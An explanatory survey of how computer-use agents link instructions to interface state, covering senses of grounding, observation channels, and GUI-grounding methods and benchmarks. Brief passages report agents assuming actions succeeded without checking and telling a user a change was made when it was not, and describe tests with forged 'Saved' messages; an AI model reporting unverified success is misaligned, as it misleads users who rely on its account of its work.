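# How Language-Model Agents Link Language to the State of an Interface, and How That Link Fails

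## What it means for an agent to be grounded in an interface

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates software by repeatedly observing an interface and issuing actions such as clicks and typing. Anthropic and OpenAI offer developers tools for building such agents, which can do office tasks such as filling in forms, moving files and changing a booking. The user usually gives the instruction in a sentence or two of ordinary language, and much of its meaning depends on what the software contains at that moment.

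*A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (van Dam, 2025) uses the request "raise the amount to 40" to show how the meaning of a request depends on the open screen. If a banking app has its money-transfer screen open, the user wants to send 40 instead of the sum currently in the form. If the card-limit screen is open, the user wants a credit card with a limit of 40. The verb "raise" also depends on the screen, since it makes sense only if the current amount is below 40. If the form already shows 60, the user has probably misremembered the figure or is talking about a different one.

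### One turn of the cycle

The model interacts with the bank's page only through the harness, the program that supplies the model's observations and carries out its actions. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, compares the harness to hands on the keyboard and mouse.

Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, write the arrangement in the standard notation for agents. At time t the computer is in a state sₜ, which takes in every running process as well as the window in front. The part that matters here is the interface state: everything true of the interface at that moment, whether or not it is visible. The harness gives the model an observation oₜ, which covers only some of it. From the observation and the user's instruction i, the model picks an action according to its policy π, a probability distribution over possible actions:

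aₜ ∼ π( · | oₜ, i )

The harness executes the action, the computer moves to a new state, and the harness sends a new observation. The run ends when the agent has fulfilled the instruction or reached its step limit. In this simplest version, the agent has no memory. A working agent usually needs its earlier observations too, because the payee's name may have appeared on a screen the agent has already left.

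In one turn on the transfer screen, the harness might capture a screenshot in which the Amount field contains 25. The model chooses an abstract action, "replace the 25 in the Amount field with 40". The agent then has to turn that description into input the computer can execute, in this case a triple click at particular coordinates to select the old figure, followed by the keystrokes 4 and 0. The harness performs both and captures the screen again, and the model checks that the field now contains 40 before pressing the button that sends the money.

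A click can miss a field even when the model has located it correctly, because harnesses often shrink screenshots before sending them to the model. If the real display is 2880 pixels wide, the screenshot is 1440, and the model correctly places the field at (700, 420) in the screenshot, the harness must click at (1400, 840). If the harness doesn't convert the coordinates, it will click halfway between the field and the top-left corner of the screen. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026), a paper on a tool layer for desktop agents, describes confusion between coordinate systems as a common failure.

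The agent also does not always observe the interface between actions. Both companies' tools let the model send several actions in one reply, which the harness runs in order. According to Anthropic's documentation for its tool, *Computer use tool*, the harness should stop at the first action that fails, because later actions usually depend on earlier ones. For example, typed text goes to whatever the last click selected. When a click succeeds, the harness need only return a short text such as "OK". That text is evidence that the harness issued the click, but the agent needs a new observation to find out whether the page reacted. The same documentation warns that Claude, Anthropic's model, sometimes assumes that an action succeeded without checking.

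### Three meanings of "grounding"

Sager and colleagues use "grounding" for the step from "click submit button" to a click at the button's coordinates. Other researchers give the term quite different meanings, and the differences matter when an agent both operates software and talks to its user.

One sense of grounding comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never reaches the things the words stand for. Harnad argued that a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position, and that any meaning in its symbols comes from the people who read them. He proposed tying the elementary symbols to the senses through stored analogues of sensory input and learned detectors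 that can tell, say, horses from everything else.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask the same question about language models, which compute over vectors instead of symbols. They distinguish five notions of grounding and conclude that the relevant one is referential grounding, which connects a word or an internal state to a thing in the world. In their view, linking words to images is not enough for this, because it connects one representation to another. Likewise, a model that matches the word "amount" to a patch of pixels in a screenshot has linked a word to a picture, which may be out of date or omit something important about the field.

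An agent on a bank page needs much less than Harnad asked for. It has to click the right box, whether or not the model's word "amount" has a meaning of its own. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT in 1968, met this lower requirement with hand-written rules that connected words like "red" and "block" to the virtual objects it moved on command. A computer-use agent mostly lacks such rules and has to work out the connection on each new page from whatever the harness sends. Researchers call this graphical user interface (GUI) grounding, which means finding the on-screen control that an instruction describes and returning its location or identifier.

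In the study of conversation, grounding instead means establishing that what was said has been understood. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe an exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She answers "have a car?" and says no only after he replies "yeah". Clark and Brennan argue that Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until Barbara showed that she had understood it. On their account, a contribution to a conversation has two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of understanding. Both try to reach a shared belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". What they establish this way becomes part of their common ground, the things they have established that they both understand and accept. An absence of complaints is usually not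 enough, so people look for positive evidence, such as a reply that fits the question.

A banking assistant can show how it understood a request by highlighting the Amount field and replying that the transfer to Robert is now 40 euros. The user can then accept the change or correct it by saying "no, the card limit". Van Dam considers this kind of feedback a basic requirement for a voice assistant, along with the ability to handle a correction such as "No 40" after "Transfer 50 euros to Robert".

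Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, found that researchers in natural language processing had mostly neglected this second sense. The field used the word for any linking of text to data or to another medium, such as images. The typical system they describe is static. A user asks about the weather, the system looks it up, and both treat the database as correct. In dynamic grounding, which Chandu and colleagues want the field to prioritise, the agent asks or confirms and the user clarifies, as many times as needed, before anyone consults the data. Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, also distinguish conversational grounding from Harnad's problem but accept that the two are related.

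They are related because two parties can attach the same words to different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this point about human speakers, and it also applies to a user and an agent, who may be looking at different screens. If the user has the transfer form open on a phone while the agent's last screenshot is of the card-limit page, each has a valid referent for "the amount", and they can discover the mismatch only by talking to each other.

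The third sense concerns evidence. People may call an agent's report that "the amount is now 40" grounded if it is based on something the agent observed, and ungrounded if the model produced it because such tasks usually end that way. The closest of Coelho Mollo and Millière's five notions is epistemic grounding, which links language to stored information. Their example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that searched a base of medical rules to suggest diagnoses for blood infections. A computer-use agent has no ready-made store of information about the outcomes of its own actions, so its report can be no more reliable than the observations it collected during the run.

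From here on, we use "grounding" without a qualifier in the referential sense, to mean the link between words and the controls and values of a particular interface at a particular time. Common ground matters when the conversation determines what the user is referring to, as with "the other one" or "same as last time". When the evidential sense matters, we refer to evidence instead.

### The screen, the server and the agent's belief

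"The amount" on a bank page can have three values at once. The displayed state is what the page shows. The backend state is what the application has stored, in this case on the bank's server. The agent's belief is what the agent relies on in its next actions and reports. If an agent reports that the amount is 40, it believes this in the sense used here, which implies nothing about the model's inner life.

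The screen, the application's records and the agent's report can all differ. For example, a user asks an agent to raise a monthly standing order from 25 to 40. The agent clicks in the field, which puts the cursor after the existing figure, and types 40 without deleting anything, so the field reads 2540. It then presses Save without looking again. The server rejects the request because 2540 exceeds the account's limit, but a bug makes the page display "Saved" anyway. The screen now shows 2540, the bank's records still hold 25, and the agent tells the user that the amount is 40. A screenshot taken at this point would reveal the typing error, but the "Saved" message would mislead the agent about the bank's records.

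The example is invented, but researchers have documented both kinds of gap. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of how agents continue after an imperfect return to an earlier state, describes a gap between an agent's belief and the display. The agent went on as if a font-selection panel were still open, although a terminal window by then covered the screen and the panel no longer showed.

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) deliberately create this gap between display and server in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. In some of their tests, the website returns an apparently successful response but leaves the server unchanged, and in others a forged "Saved" message appears. They score every run on the final backend state, so a run fails if the change was never saved, whatever the agent reports. They also require that the agent be able to detect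 each fault, for example by reading the form back. In the bank case, reloading the page would most likely bring back the 25.

Yin and colleagues also trace such gaps to four layers of a web application: the content already in it, the state of the server, the network traffic, and the page in the browser. On the bank's site, the content might include two payees called Robert. A timestamp scrambled on the server could put last month's transfer at the top of the list. The network could deliver an old copy of the balance. The page might ignore a click or place the label "Amount" beside the wrong box. An agent that observes only the page sees the effects of problems in the other three layers but may not be able to tell which layer caused them.

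### What the harness lets the model see

*HealthAdminBench* (2026), a benchmark of administrative tasks in healthcare, writes the observation as a function of the state, O(sₜ). The harness's designer chooses this function, so the same screen can produce different observations. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) concludes that this choice determines what an agent can know, verify, and trust enough to act on. Agents receive observations through five main channels.

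A screenshot is the most general kind of observation, since nearly every application draws something on a screen. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans several operating systems, captures the whole device screen at every step and uses no other observations in its main protocol. A screenshot preserves layout, colour and which elements cover others. It leaves out anything below the visible part of the page, and shrinking it can make small text unreadable, which is why Anthropic's tool includes a zoom action that captures one region at full resolution. It also gives little information about how the software will behave. Liu and colleagues point out that a picture may contain the word "Send" without showing whether it belongs to a working button.

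Some harnesses draw numbered marks over the screenshot, one for each control they have detected. The model can then answer "7" and leave the coordinates to the harness, which makes the chosen control easier to hit. The marks don't show whether a control works, and the model can't choose a control by number if the detector missed it.

The DOM is the structured document from which a browser draws a web page, and a harness can send some or all of it to the model as text. This gives the model names and nesting that a picture doesn't contain. But real pages are long, so harnesses shorten them. Sager and colleagues describe methods that keep only a few attributes, such as an element's id, class and name. Pruning this much will remove the attribute that marks a button as disabled. A less obvious problem is that an HTML input's "value" attribute holds its starting value, while the browser keeps newly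 typed text elsewhere. A harness that only copies the markup can therefore report the starting value, say 25, after the agent has typed 40.

Software also provides screen readers with an accessibility tree, which lists its controls with their names, roles and values. Liu and colleagues note that the tree can include whether a control is enabled, focused or selected, and which actions it supports. When developers have done the work, the tree is a nearly ideal description of a form. Often they have not, and the trees of real applications can be incomplete, out of date or wrong. Sager and colleagues single out the Windows version as frequently poor because Windows applications use so many different toolkits. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents for blind computer users, raises a similar concern about the web, where neither the DOM nor the tree necessarily matches the current interface.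 *A11y-Compressor* (2026) notes that when a dialog opens and blocks the page behind it, the tree lists the dialog's buttons alongside the blocked ones, without showing that the dialog is in front, as the screen does. An agent may therefore choose a button that it cannot press.

Benchmarks can make this channel look better than it is. HealthAdminBench gives its agents a list of controls with stable identifiers, which, according to the paper, real health-record systems typically don't expose.

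An agent can also read a program's state directly instead of through the page. It calls a function that returns, for example, the contents of a spreadsheet or a list of emails. Applications can offer such functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to software. In the documentation for its coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic describes screen control as the broadest and slowest option and says that Claude tries more precise tools first. OS-Omni's optional terminal output is similar to direct reading and is meant for command-line work where a screenshot may not capture all the relevant text.

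However, a "direct" reading may still be a reading of the displayed state. In van Dam's architecture, the assistant queries the layer of the program that prepares data for display and receives a text version of what the user sees. This gives it a cleaner reading of the displayed state, but to learn what the bank has stored, the function must query the stored record itself. A function that does so may reveal nothing about the user's screen, and the user could be looking at the card-limit page while the agent reads out transfers.

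The table below compares the channels for the standing order before the agent has typed anything. The last column covers the moment after the agent has pressed Save.

| Channel | How the Amount field reaches the model | Is the Save button enabled? | Did the save reach the server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | A picture of a box with "25" in it | Only from its look, such as grey lettering | Only the page's message |
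| Screenshot with numbered marks | The same picture with a tag such as "7" | Only from its look | Only the page's message |
| DOM text | An input element with a name and perhaps a value | Yes, if the harness keeps that attribute | Only the page's message |
| Accessibility tree | Text field, "Amount", value 25 | Yes, if the application reports it correctly | Only the page's message |
| Direct reading | amount = 25 | Only if the application exposes it | Yes, if the function reads the stored record |

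An agent confined to the first four can still learn something about the server, but it has to make the page fetch the record again and then look. Combining channels helps only when the harness or the model has some way of deciding which to believe when they disagree. (How the channels compare in performance is a separate matter, and it bears on when to withhold the interface altogether.)

### What a grounded action has to get right

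Liu and colleagues criticize control by screenshot for combining three decisions in one click: which object to target, which physical action to perform on it, and what will count as confirmation afterwards. When the step fails, it is hard to tell which decision was wrong. The bank example suggests a somewhat longer list of questions.

An agent may not be able to tell from the label alone which thing the user means. In van Dam's example, a "Cancel" button partway through a checkout might abandon the purchase or only close a pop-up.

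A grounded agent can tell whether the target of an instruction is on the current screen. If a user asks it to raise an amount, for example, the bank's home page may not show that amount. An agent that assumes the target is always on the current screen will choose some other element, perhaps the search box.

An agent acts on an observation made earlier, so the interface may have changed by the time it acts. Sager and colleagues found that researchers studying these agents commonly assume the screen doesn't change between actions, whereas a real banking app may log the user out or cover the form with a notification.

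An agent cannot tell from the harness's "OK" whether its action worked, and a "Saved" message is only as reliable as the page's code.

An agent can find the right control on a current screen and press it successfully, yet still do something the user didn't ask for. Whether an action serves the task depends on the user's request, so the agent can't determine this from the interface alone. Yin and colleagues account for this in their scoring. One task asks the agent to mark all five unread invoice emails as read, and an agent that also marks one unrelated message fails. For the transfer, the agent has to change the amount to 40 and leave the payee, date and card limit unchanged.

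## Finding the control an instruction names

Once the agent has decided to "click the Amount field" to change the amount on the transfer screen, it must find where to click. Researchers usually test this ability to locate a control on its own, with one screenshot, one instruction and no earlier screens.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleDiag*, a set of controlled experiments on GUI grounding, state the task in its usual form. The model receives a screenshot I and an instruction q and returns a point p = (x, y). Each example comes with a box B around the target, and the answer is correct if p lies inside B. Accuracy over N examples is then

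accuracy = (1/N) · Σ 1[pᵢ ∈ Bᵢ]

where the bracket is worth 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Some models return a box instead of a point. Kumbhar, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards GUI Agents*, accept a predicted box if its centre lies inside the true one and the model has also chosen the right kind of action, such as clicking or typing.

Neither rule gives credit for a near miss or distinguishes a click on empty space from a click on the wrong button. The task in this form also assumes that the target is on the screen. A later section covers what an agent should do when it isn't.

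### How a model arrives at a point

The least demanding method is to have the model choose a control by number, as with the numbered marks described earlier, and let the harness click the centre of that control's box. The click's accuracy depends on the list of boxes. Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the detector OmniParser on Windows screenshots in *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?* and found that some of its boxes were empty, some held part of a control or several controls, and some surrounded plain text. If one box covers both the Amount field and the currency menu beside it, the click may open the menu even when the model picks the right number.

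Many models write the coordinates as text. In the format that Kumbhar and colleagues use, "lclick [42,180,120,250]" is an instruction to click inside the box with those corners, on a scale from 0 to 1000 in each direction. The harness divides each number by 1000 and multiplies it by the width or height of the screen. A language model needs no extra parts for this, since it writes digits the same way it writes words. But this is slow, because the model normally has to run again for every piece of text it adds. In *PixelOne*, Tian, Dong and colleagues (2026) counted about 35 runs per target for one such model, GUI-Owl-1.5, and about 11 for another, UI-Venus-2-9B.

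Other methods locate the target without writing out its coordinates. The image-processing part of a model cuts the screenshot into square patches, for example 32 pixels wide, and represents each patch as a vector. GUI-Actor, a 2025 system, scores every patch against the instruction using attention, the operation with which these models weigh one part of their input against another. During training, every patch that overlaps the target counts as correct, so the model doesn't have to reproduce one arbitrary point inside a button. At run time the scores determine where to click, and an optional verifier can choose among several candidates. In *Seg2Click*, which uses GUI-Actor as a main point of comparison, Wang and Huang (2026) object that each patch gets a single score, even when half of it shows the target and half shows a neighbouring control.

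Their own method, Seg2Click, gives every pixel a score:

1. The model reads the screenshot, the instruction and a placeholder at the end. The model's internal state at the placeholder summarises what it is looking for.
2. A decoder combines that summary with the features of each patch and outputs a separate score for every pixel in the patch.
3. The scores form a mask over the screenshot, with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel that estimates whether a click there would carry out the instruction.
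4. A fixed rule keeps the pixels above 0.5, takes the largest connected group and clicks its centre of mass.

Wang and Huang compared the approaches on the 1,581 examples in the ScreenSpot-Pro benchmark, using one small model (0.8 billion parameters). Seg2Click made 24 more correct clicks than the same model trained to write coordinates. The coordinate-writing model made 53 more than their reproduction of GUI-Actor, which scores patches, so predicting a region instead of a point doesn't help by itself. Seg2Click's small gain over coordinates (about 1.5 percentage points) depended on the finer scores inside each patch.

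PixelOne also works in a single run, by treating the patches as answers to a multiple-choice question. The model computes a vector q that summarises the instruction and a vector hⱼ for each patch j. It then scores each patch by the angle between the two after a learned transformation of each:

aⱼ = α · cos(W_q q, W_k hⱼ) + b

The model selects the highest-scoring patch, and a small second component picks the best pixel inside it. Tian and colleagues first train a "teacher" that searches the screenshot in stages. It lays a 4 × 4 grid over the screenshot, chooses a row and a column, and keeps the two best cells. It then enlarges each of these, searches it with an 8 × 8 grid, and repeats this step once more. On a screen 3840 pixels wide, the cells would be 960, then 120, then 15 pixels wide if each enlargement showed exactly one cell. The final model, the "student", starts from the teacher's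 parameters and learns to imitate its preferences among regions without doing the search. The main benefit of the single run is speed. The larger version averages 83.8% over four benchmarks at 0.43 seconds per click, while UI-Venus-2-9B, which writes coordinates, averages 85.0% at 0.58 seconds.

A model that clicks the most probable pixel can miss the target even when most of the probability lies inside it. If ten pixels inside the target each have a probability of 0.09, they hold 90% of the total, but the model will click a pixel outside the target that has a probability of 0.10. Tian and colleagues therefore train PixelOne's second component to rank at least one pixel inside the target above every pixel outside it. With the choice of patch held fixed, this raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by 4.1 points.

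Methods in the last family run any of these models more than once. The harness prompts the model for a point on the full screenshot, crops the area around that point, enlarges the crop and prompts the model again. If the crop's left edge is at x₀, its width is w, and the new point lies a fraction u of the way across, the click's horizontal position on the original screen is x₀ + u·w. *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Phoulady, 2026) uses crops of half the screen's width and height. With the model Indeed-UI-32B on ScreenSpot-Pro, the second pass corrected 184 of the first pass's errors but made 42 correct clicks wrong, typically because the crop cut out the toolbar or panel that identified the target.

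GroundCascade tries to keep the corrections and avoid the damage. If the two answers differ by no more than 1% of the screen in either direction, it accepts the second. Otherwise it gets a pair of answers from another model, and if the two models still disagree, it requests a final prediction on a crop that contains all the proposed points. This raised accuracy from 82.7% to 85.3%, with an average of 2.56 model calls per request.

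*MHVF* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses more computation. The system samples eight answers besides the model's default one, groups those that lie close together, and zooms in on up to four places. In each crop, the model locates the target again. The system then draws a red ring there and prompts the same model to judge, yes or no, whether the ringed element matches the instruction. The candidate's score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". A second round searches more closely around the best candidate. With this method, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, rose from 23.6% to 53.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, although one request can take up to 29 model outputs. But GTA1-7B, a model specialised in grounding, lost 3.0 points on a benchmark of more ordinary screens.

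### A 24-pixel icon on a 3840-pixel screen

A model can recognise the right icon, locate it to within half a percent of the screen's width, and still score zero because its click misses. On a screen 3840 pixels wide, one step of the 0-to-1000 scale is 3.84 pixels. A toolbar icon 24 pixels wide extends 12 pixels to either side of its centre. A click that is off by three steps horizontally lands 11.5 pixels from the centre and just hits, while one that is off by four lands 15.4 pixels away and misses.

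Shrinking the screenshot makes this harder. Many models accept only a limited number of pixels P. If a screenshot of W by H pixels exceeds the limit, the software scales both sides by the factor that Chen and colleagues give as

s = min(1, √(P / (W·H)))

The table applies this to a screen of 3840 by 2160 pixels. The last column shows how much of a 32-pixel patch the icon fills if it falls entirely inside one.

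| Pixel limit | Screenshot the model receives | Width of the icon | Share of one patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 million or more | 3840 × 2160 | 24 pixels | 56% |
| 2.1 million | 1920 × 1080 | 12 pixels | 14% |
| 1 million | 1333 × 750 | 8.3 pixels | 7% |

Icons for "align left" and "align centre" may look the same when they are eight pixels across. Each pixel of error in the smallest version also becomes 2.88 pixels on the real screen, so a five-pixel error is enough to miss the icon.

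Zooming helps with both problems. A crop of half the width and height has 2.1 million pixels, so a model with that limit sees the icon at its full 24 pixels. One step of the scale is now 1.92 pixels, so the model can be off by six steps and still hit the icon.

Models that shrink large screenshots do become much less accurate on high-resolution software. Tian and colleagues tested one such model, GUI-Decisions-31B, which scored 88.7% on the ordinary screens of ScreenSpot V2 but 12.0% on the high-resolution screens of ScreenSpot-Pro. PixelOne's smaller version, which works at full resolution, scored 92.9% and 68.1%. The two models differ in many other ways, including the amount of training data (21,000 examples against 500,000), so resolution can't explain the whole gap.

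### Learning from labelled screens and from trial and error

Nearly all of these models begin with supervised training on triples of a screenshot, an instruction and the target's bounding box. Such triples are easy to collect from web pages, because the browser already has the position and text of each element. Desktop programs often provide only the screenshot. Jandial and colleagues point out that only 54,000 of the 2.23 million screenshots in OS-Atlas come from desktops. Developers can also generate pages. In *Learning to Look Beyond Screens*, Yao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the code for an interface, then open it in a browser and record each control's position.

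Supervised training rewards a model that writes coordinates for reproducing the digits in the label, even though any point inside the target would be correct. If the label is 500 and the target extends from 480 to 520, training treats 510 as an error. Seg2Click and GUI-Actor avoid this by learning from the target's whole box.

Reinforcement learning avoids it differently, by scoring the click itself. The model tries the same example several times, and a simple rule gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the click lands in the box and 0 if it doesn't. In GRPO, a common method, the training software compares each attempt's reward with the group average, then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. GTA1-7B learned from this kind of reward.

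With a hit-or-miss reward, the model learns nothing from an example if all eight attempts hit or all eight miss, because every attempt's reward equals the average. In the ScaleDiag experiments, Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers per example from four models, and only 23.1% of the cases contained both hits and misses. For MAI-UI-8B, a model specialized for grounding, the share was 9.2%.

A distance-based reward gives closer misses a higher score, so a click 20 pixels from the target gets more than one on the far side of the screen. One possible form is r = exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance from the target's centre and σ sets how quickly the reward falls. The designer has to adjust σ to the target, because a click 15 pixels from the centre lands inside a wide text field but misses a 24-pixel icon. This kind of reward also gives some credit to a near miss that would have pressed an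 adjacent button.

Yao and colleagues combine a hit-or-miss reward for the final click with a graded reward for zooming. The graded reward increases as the model's crops fit the target's box more closely and decreases for repeated or unnecessary crops. The model receives it only if the final click hits the target. This training raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 75.0% after supervised training to 81.2%.

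### Progress on ScreenSpot-Pro

ScreenSpot-Pro consists of high-resolution screenshots of professional software, including design, engineering and scientific programs. It has become the standard hard test, and scores on it have risen quickly.

| System | Year | How it finds the point | Accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeClick | 2024 | Coordinates as text | 1.1% | Wang and Huang |
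| OS-Atlas-7B | 2025 | Coordinates as text | 18.9% | Wang and Huang |
| UI-TARS-7B | January 2025 | Coordinates as text | 35.7% | Wang and Huang |
| GUI-Actor-7B with verifier | 2025 | Patches | 47.7% | Wang and Huang |
| Seg2Click-9B | 2026 | Mask of pixels | 55.2% | Wang and Huang |
| PixelOne-Pro-35B | 2026 | Patch, then pixel, in one run | 72.0% | Tian and colleagues |
| GroundCascade | 2026 | Zooming with two models | 85.3% | Phoulady and Phoulady |
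| GUI-Lens with GPT-5.5 | 2026 | Crops for a general-purpose model | 87.9% | Phoulady and Phoulady |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | General-purpose model | 92.7% | Phoulady and Phoulady |

The table isn't a fair comparison of the methods, since the underlying models differ in size and age. Still, general-purpose models take the top two places. According to a blog post by the software company Powerdrill, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached its score without tools, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9%. If so, the strongest models no longer need an external zooming procedure to find most small controls, though the procedure can still improve weaker models with few extra resources.

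GPT-6 Astra finds 92.7% of the 1,581 targets on ScreenSpot-Pro and misses about 115. Icons have long been harder for models to find than text. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-27B found 82.4% of the benchmark's text targets and 50.2% of its icons. These scores measure click accuracy rather than how often an agent finishes a task.

### Changing the screen or the wording

A benchmark usually shows each screen once, with one instruction that names the target directly, so a model could do well by matching words or by learning where a search box tends to be. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, tested for this by changing one thing at a time. They took 390 steps from archived web pages and rendered each page in four ways: unchanged, zoomed out to 70%, with smaller text, and restyled with different colours and shuffled buttons. For each version they wrote a direct instruction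 ("Click on 'Submit' button") and a relational one ("Click on the button above 'Email'"). They ran three 7-billion-parameter models that share the same base and differ only in later training.

The relational instructions did the most damage. These are the results on the unchanged pages:

| Model | Later training | Direct instruction | Relational instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None specific to interfaces | 86.9% | 45.0% |
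| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Supervised training and preference training on interfaces | 91.0% | 35.0% |
| GTA1-7B | The same, then reinforcement learning with a click reward | 92.8% | 65.8% |

On the transfer screen, a model like UI-TARS-1.5-7B would probably find "the Amount field" but could well fail to find "the field below Payee", though both phrases describe the same box. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the gap between its scores on these two kinds of instruction narrowed from 63 to 49 points. Writing out its reasoning first made GTA1 worse on both kinds.

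Wang and colleagues take the table as some evidence that supervised training on interfaces improves name matching but weakens spatial reasoning, and that reinforcement learning partly reverses the decline. That is plausible, but GTA1 also learned from different data, and one family of models is a narrow basis for a general claim. The team also fine-tuned UI-TARS-1.5-7B on altered screens, which made it slightly worse on average. However, they adjusted only 0.042% of its parameters, so we can infer little about what fuller training on such screens could achieve.

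Zooming out to 70% lowered the models' scores by 3 to 8 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised positions, and they observed clicks where the target would have been at the original size. However, zooming out also halves the target's area, so some clicks will miss even if the model's aim is no worse. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of memorisation from that of the smaller target.

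Restyling the pages barely changed average accuracy, but about one in seven predictions (698 of 4,680) changed, with 378 going from hit to miss and 320 from miss to hit. A company that redesigned its site and checked only the average would not notice that the agent could no longer find some controls and could now find others.

To vary only the description, Jandial and colleagues chose one control in each of 100 Windows screenshots and collected about 17 valid ways of referring to it, by its look, its position or its neighbours. Operator, an OpenAI agent from 2025, missed on 13.5% of the instructions, UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 20.6% and Jedi-7B on 77.4%. Operator and UI-TARS-1.5-7B are in the reverse order on ScreenSpot-Pro, where Operator scores 36.6% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B scores 61.6% according to Jandial and colleagues, or 42.0% according to Wang and colleagues. When Jandial and colleagues varied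 only the language of an instruction, eleven of the twelve models missed less than 8% of the time. Which feature of the control the user mentions seems to matter more than how the user phrases it.

All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and those in GUI-Perturbed score between 28% and 50% on ScreenSpot-Pro, so the size of their failures can't be used to predict how GPT-6 Astra would perform. The tests do show that we can't infer a model's accuracy on other instructions or altered screens from its score for direct instructions on fixed screens. A newer model's ScreenSpot-Pro result therefore doesn't show how much it has reduced the difference between the two.

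### Target size, clutter and useful descriptions

Zooming in makes the target larger and removes what surrounds it. Liu and colleagues built ScaleDiag partly to separate these effects. In one experiment they cropped each screenshot around the true target, keeping 50%, 25% and so on down to about 3% of its area. Accuracy peaked when between 6% and 25% of the screenshot remained, and fell with smaller crops. The share of the picture filled by the target predicted the benefit better than crop size did. Cropping helped most with targets that filled very little of the screen and generally lowered accuracy on those that already filled more than 2%.

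Among the errors that cropping fixed, the median target filled just 0.32% of the picture at the first crop that worked. The 24-pixel icon fills 0.007% of its screen and would need a crop of about 566 by 318 pixels to reach that share. The crops in the test were centred on the correct answer, but a real agent has to choose the crop from its own first guess, and if that guess is far off, the crop won't contain the target.

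To test the effect of clutter alone, the researchers kept the target's screenshot at its original size and placed one or three unrelated screenshots next to it. Most models became less accurate. Models that handled small targets well did not consistently handle clutter well, so a model that does well on tiny icons may still fail on a crowded desktop.

They also tried richer instructions. Adding the target's true colour, size or shape ("It is a small blue element") had little effect and sometimes lowered accuracy. Fuller descriptions, which GPT-5.2 wrote while looking at the marked target, worked better. Averaged over seven models, accuracy rose from 57.6% to 65.4% with a description of the target's appearance and to 69.1% when the description also covered its position relative to its neighbours. Including its function and the user's goal added only another 0.8 points. For the bank, this suggests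 that the agent should turn "raise the amount to 40" into something like "the text box labelled Amount, under the payee's name, containing 25" before it looks for coordinates. However, the agent would have to get the description right without seeing the target marked, as GPT-5.2 did.

When the model sampled eight answers, at least one was correct for 5 to 11 percentage points more of the examples than its single default answer. Picking the most central of the eight points captured almost none of this gain, because the correct answer often appeared only once or twice. The agent therefore needs another way to identify the correct answer, such as the yes-or-no question in MHVF.

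### Controls that need an exact value

An agent can click anywhere inside a button's box, but the point where it releases a slider decides the value. Suppose the bank lets users set the amount with a slider 400 pixels long that runs from 0 to 500 euros. Each pixel is worth 1.25 euros, so on the 3840-pixel screen one step of the 0-to-1000 coordinate scale is worth 4.80 euros. If the slider's left end coincides with a step of the scale, the model can select 38.40 or 43.20 euros but not 40, however accurately it locates the slider. A finer coordinate scale, a keyboard shortcut or a text field would solve the problem.

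Ji, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FineState-Bench*, measured how often this kind of difficulty arises, using 2,209 screenshots of sliders, date pickers, switches and similar controls. For each example, a model must give two points, one anywhere on the control and one on the part that produces the requested value. UGround-7B, the best of eight models, found the control in 53.0% of cases and that part in 22.8%. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 36.4% and 10.0%. The gap between the two rates was widest for continuous controls such as sliders and much smaller for steppers, which have plus and minus buttons.

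When Ji and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a box around the right region, its success at setting the exact value rose by about 15 points. A verbal description without the box changed almost nothing, but in ScaleDiag descriptions helped a good deal. A description can help a model identify which control to use, but it doesn't help much with placing a point on a track. The models in this test are old, and the test used a single static screenshot, whereas a real agent could drag the slider, look at the result and correct it.

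### Just beside the right control, or squarely on the wrong one

The box rule gives the same zero to a click four pixels outside the Amount field and a click in the middle of the Cancel button. These errors have different causes and often different consequences. PixelOne picks a patch and then a pixel within it, which makes it possible to partly separate the two kinds of error. In one experiment with the larger model, the chosen patch contained at least part of the target for 1,075 of the 1,581 ScreenSpot-Pro targets, but for 185 of these the model then picked a pixel outside the target. For the other 506, the patch contained no part of the target. So about a quarter of the errors were certainly slips at the edge of the right control. The rest could be either kind, because the chosen patch could be next to the target or on the other side of the screen.

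Wang and colleagues sorted their models' failures by reading through examples. In some, the model identified the right element but clicked slightly off it. In others, it named the right element in its written reasoning but gave coordinates for an unrelated spot. In still others, it chose the wrong element, such as a pale button that resembled a search box, or the label "First Name" instead of the field underneath. On the transfer screen, the equivalent of that last mistake would be clicking the word "Amount". Many web pages move the cursor into a field when someone clicks its label, so a click that the benchmark counts as an error would sometimes do no harm.

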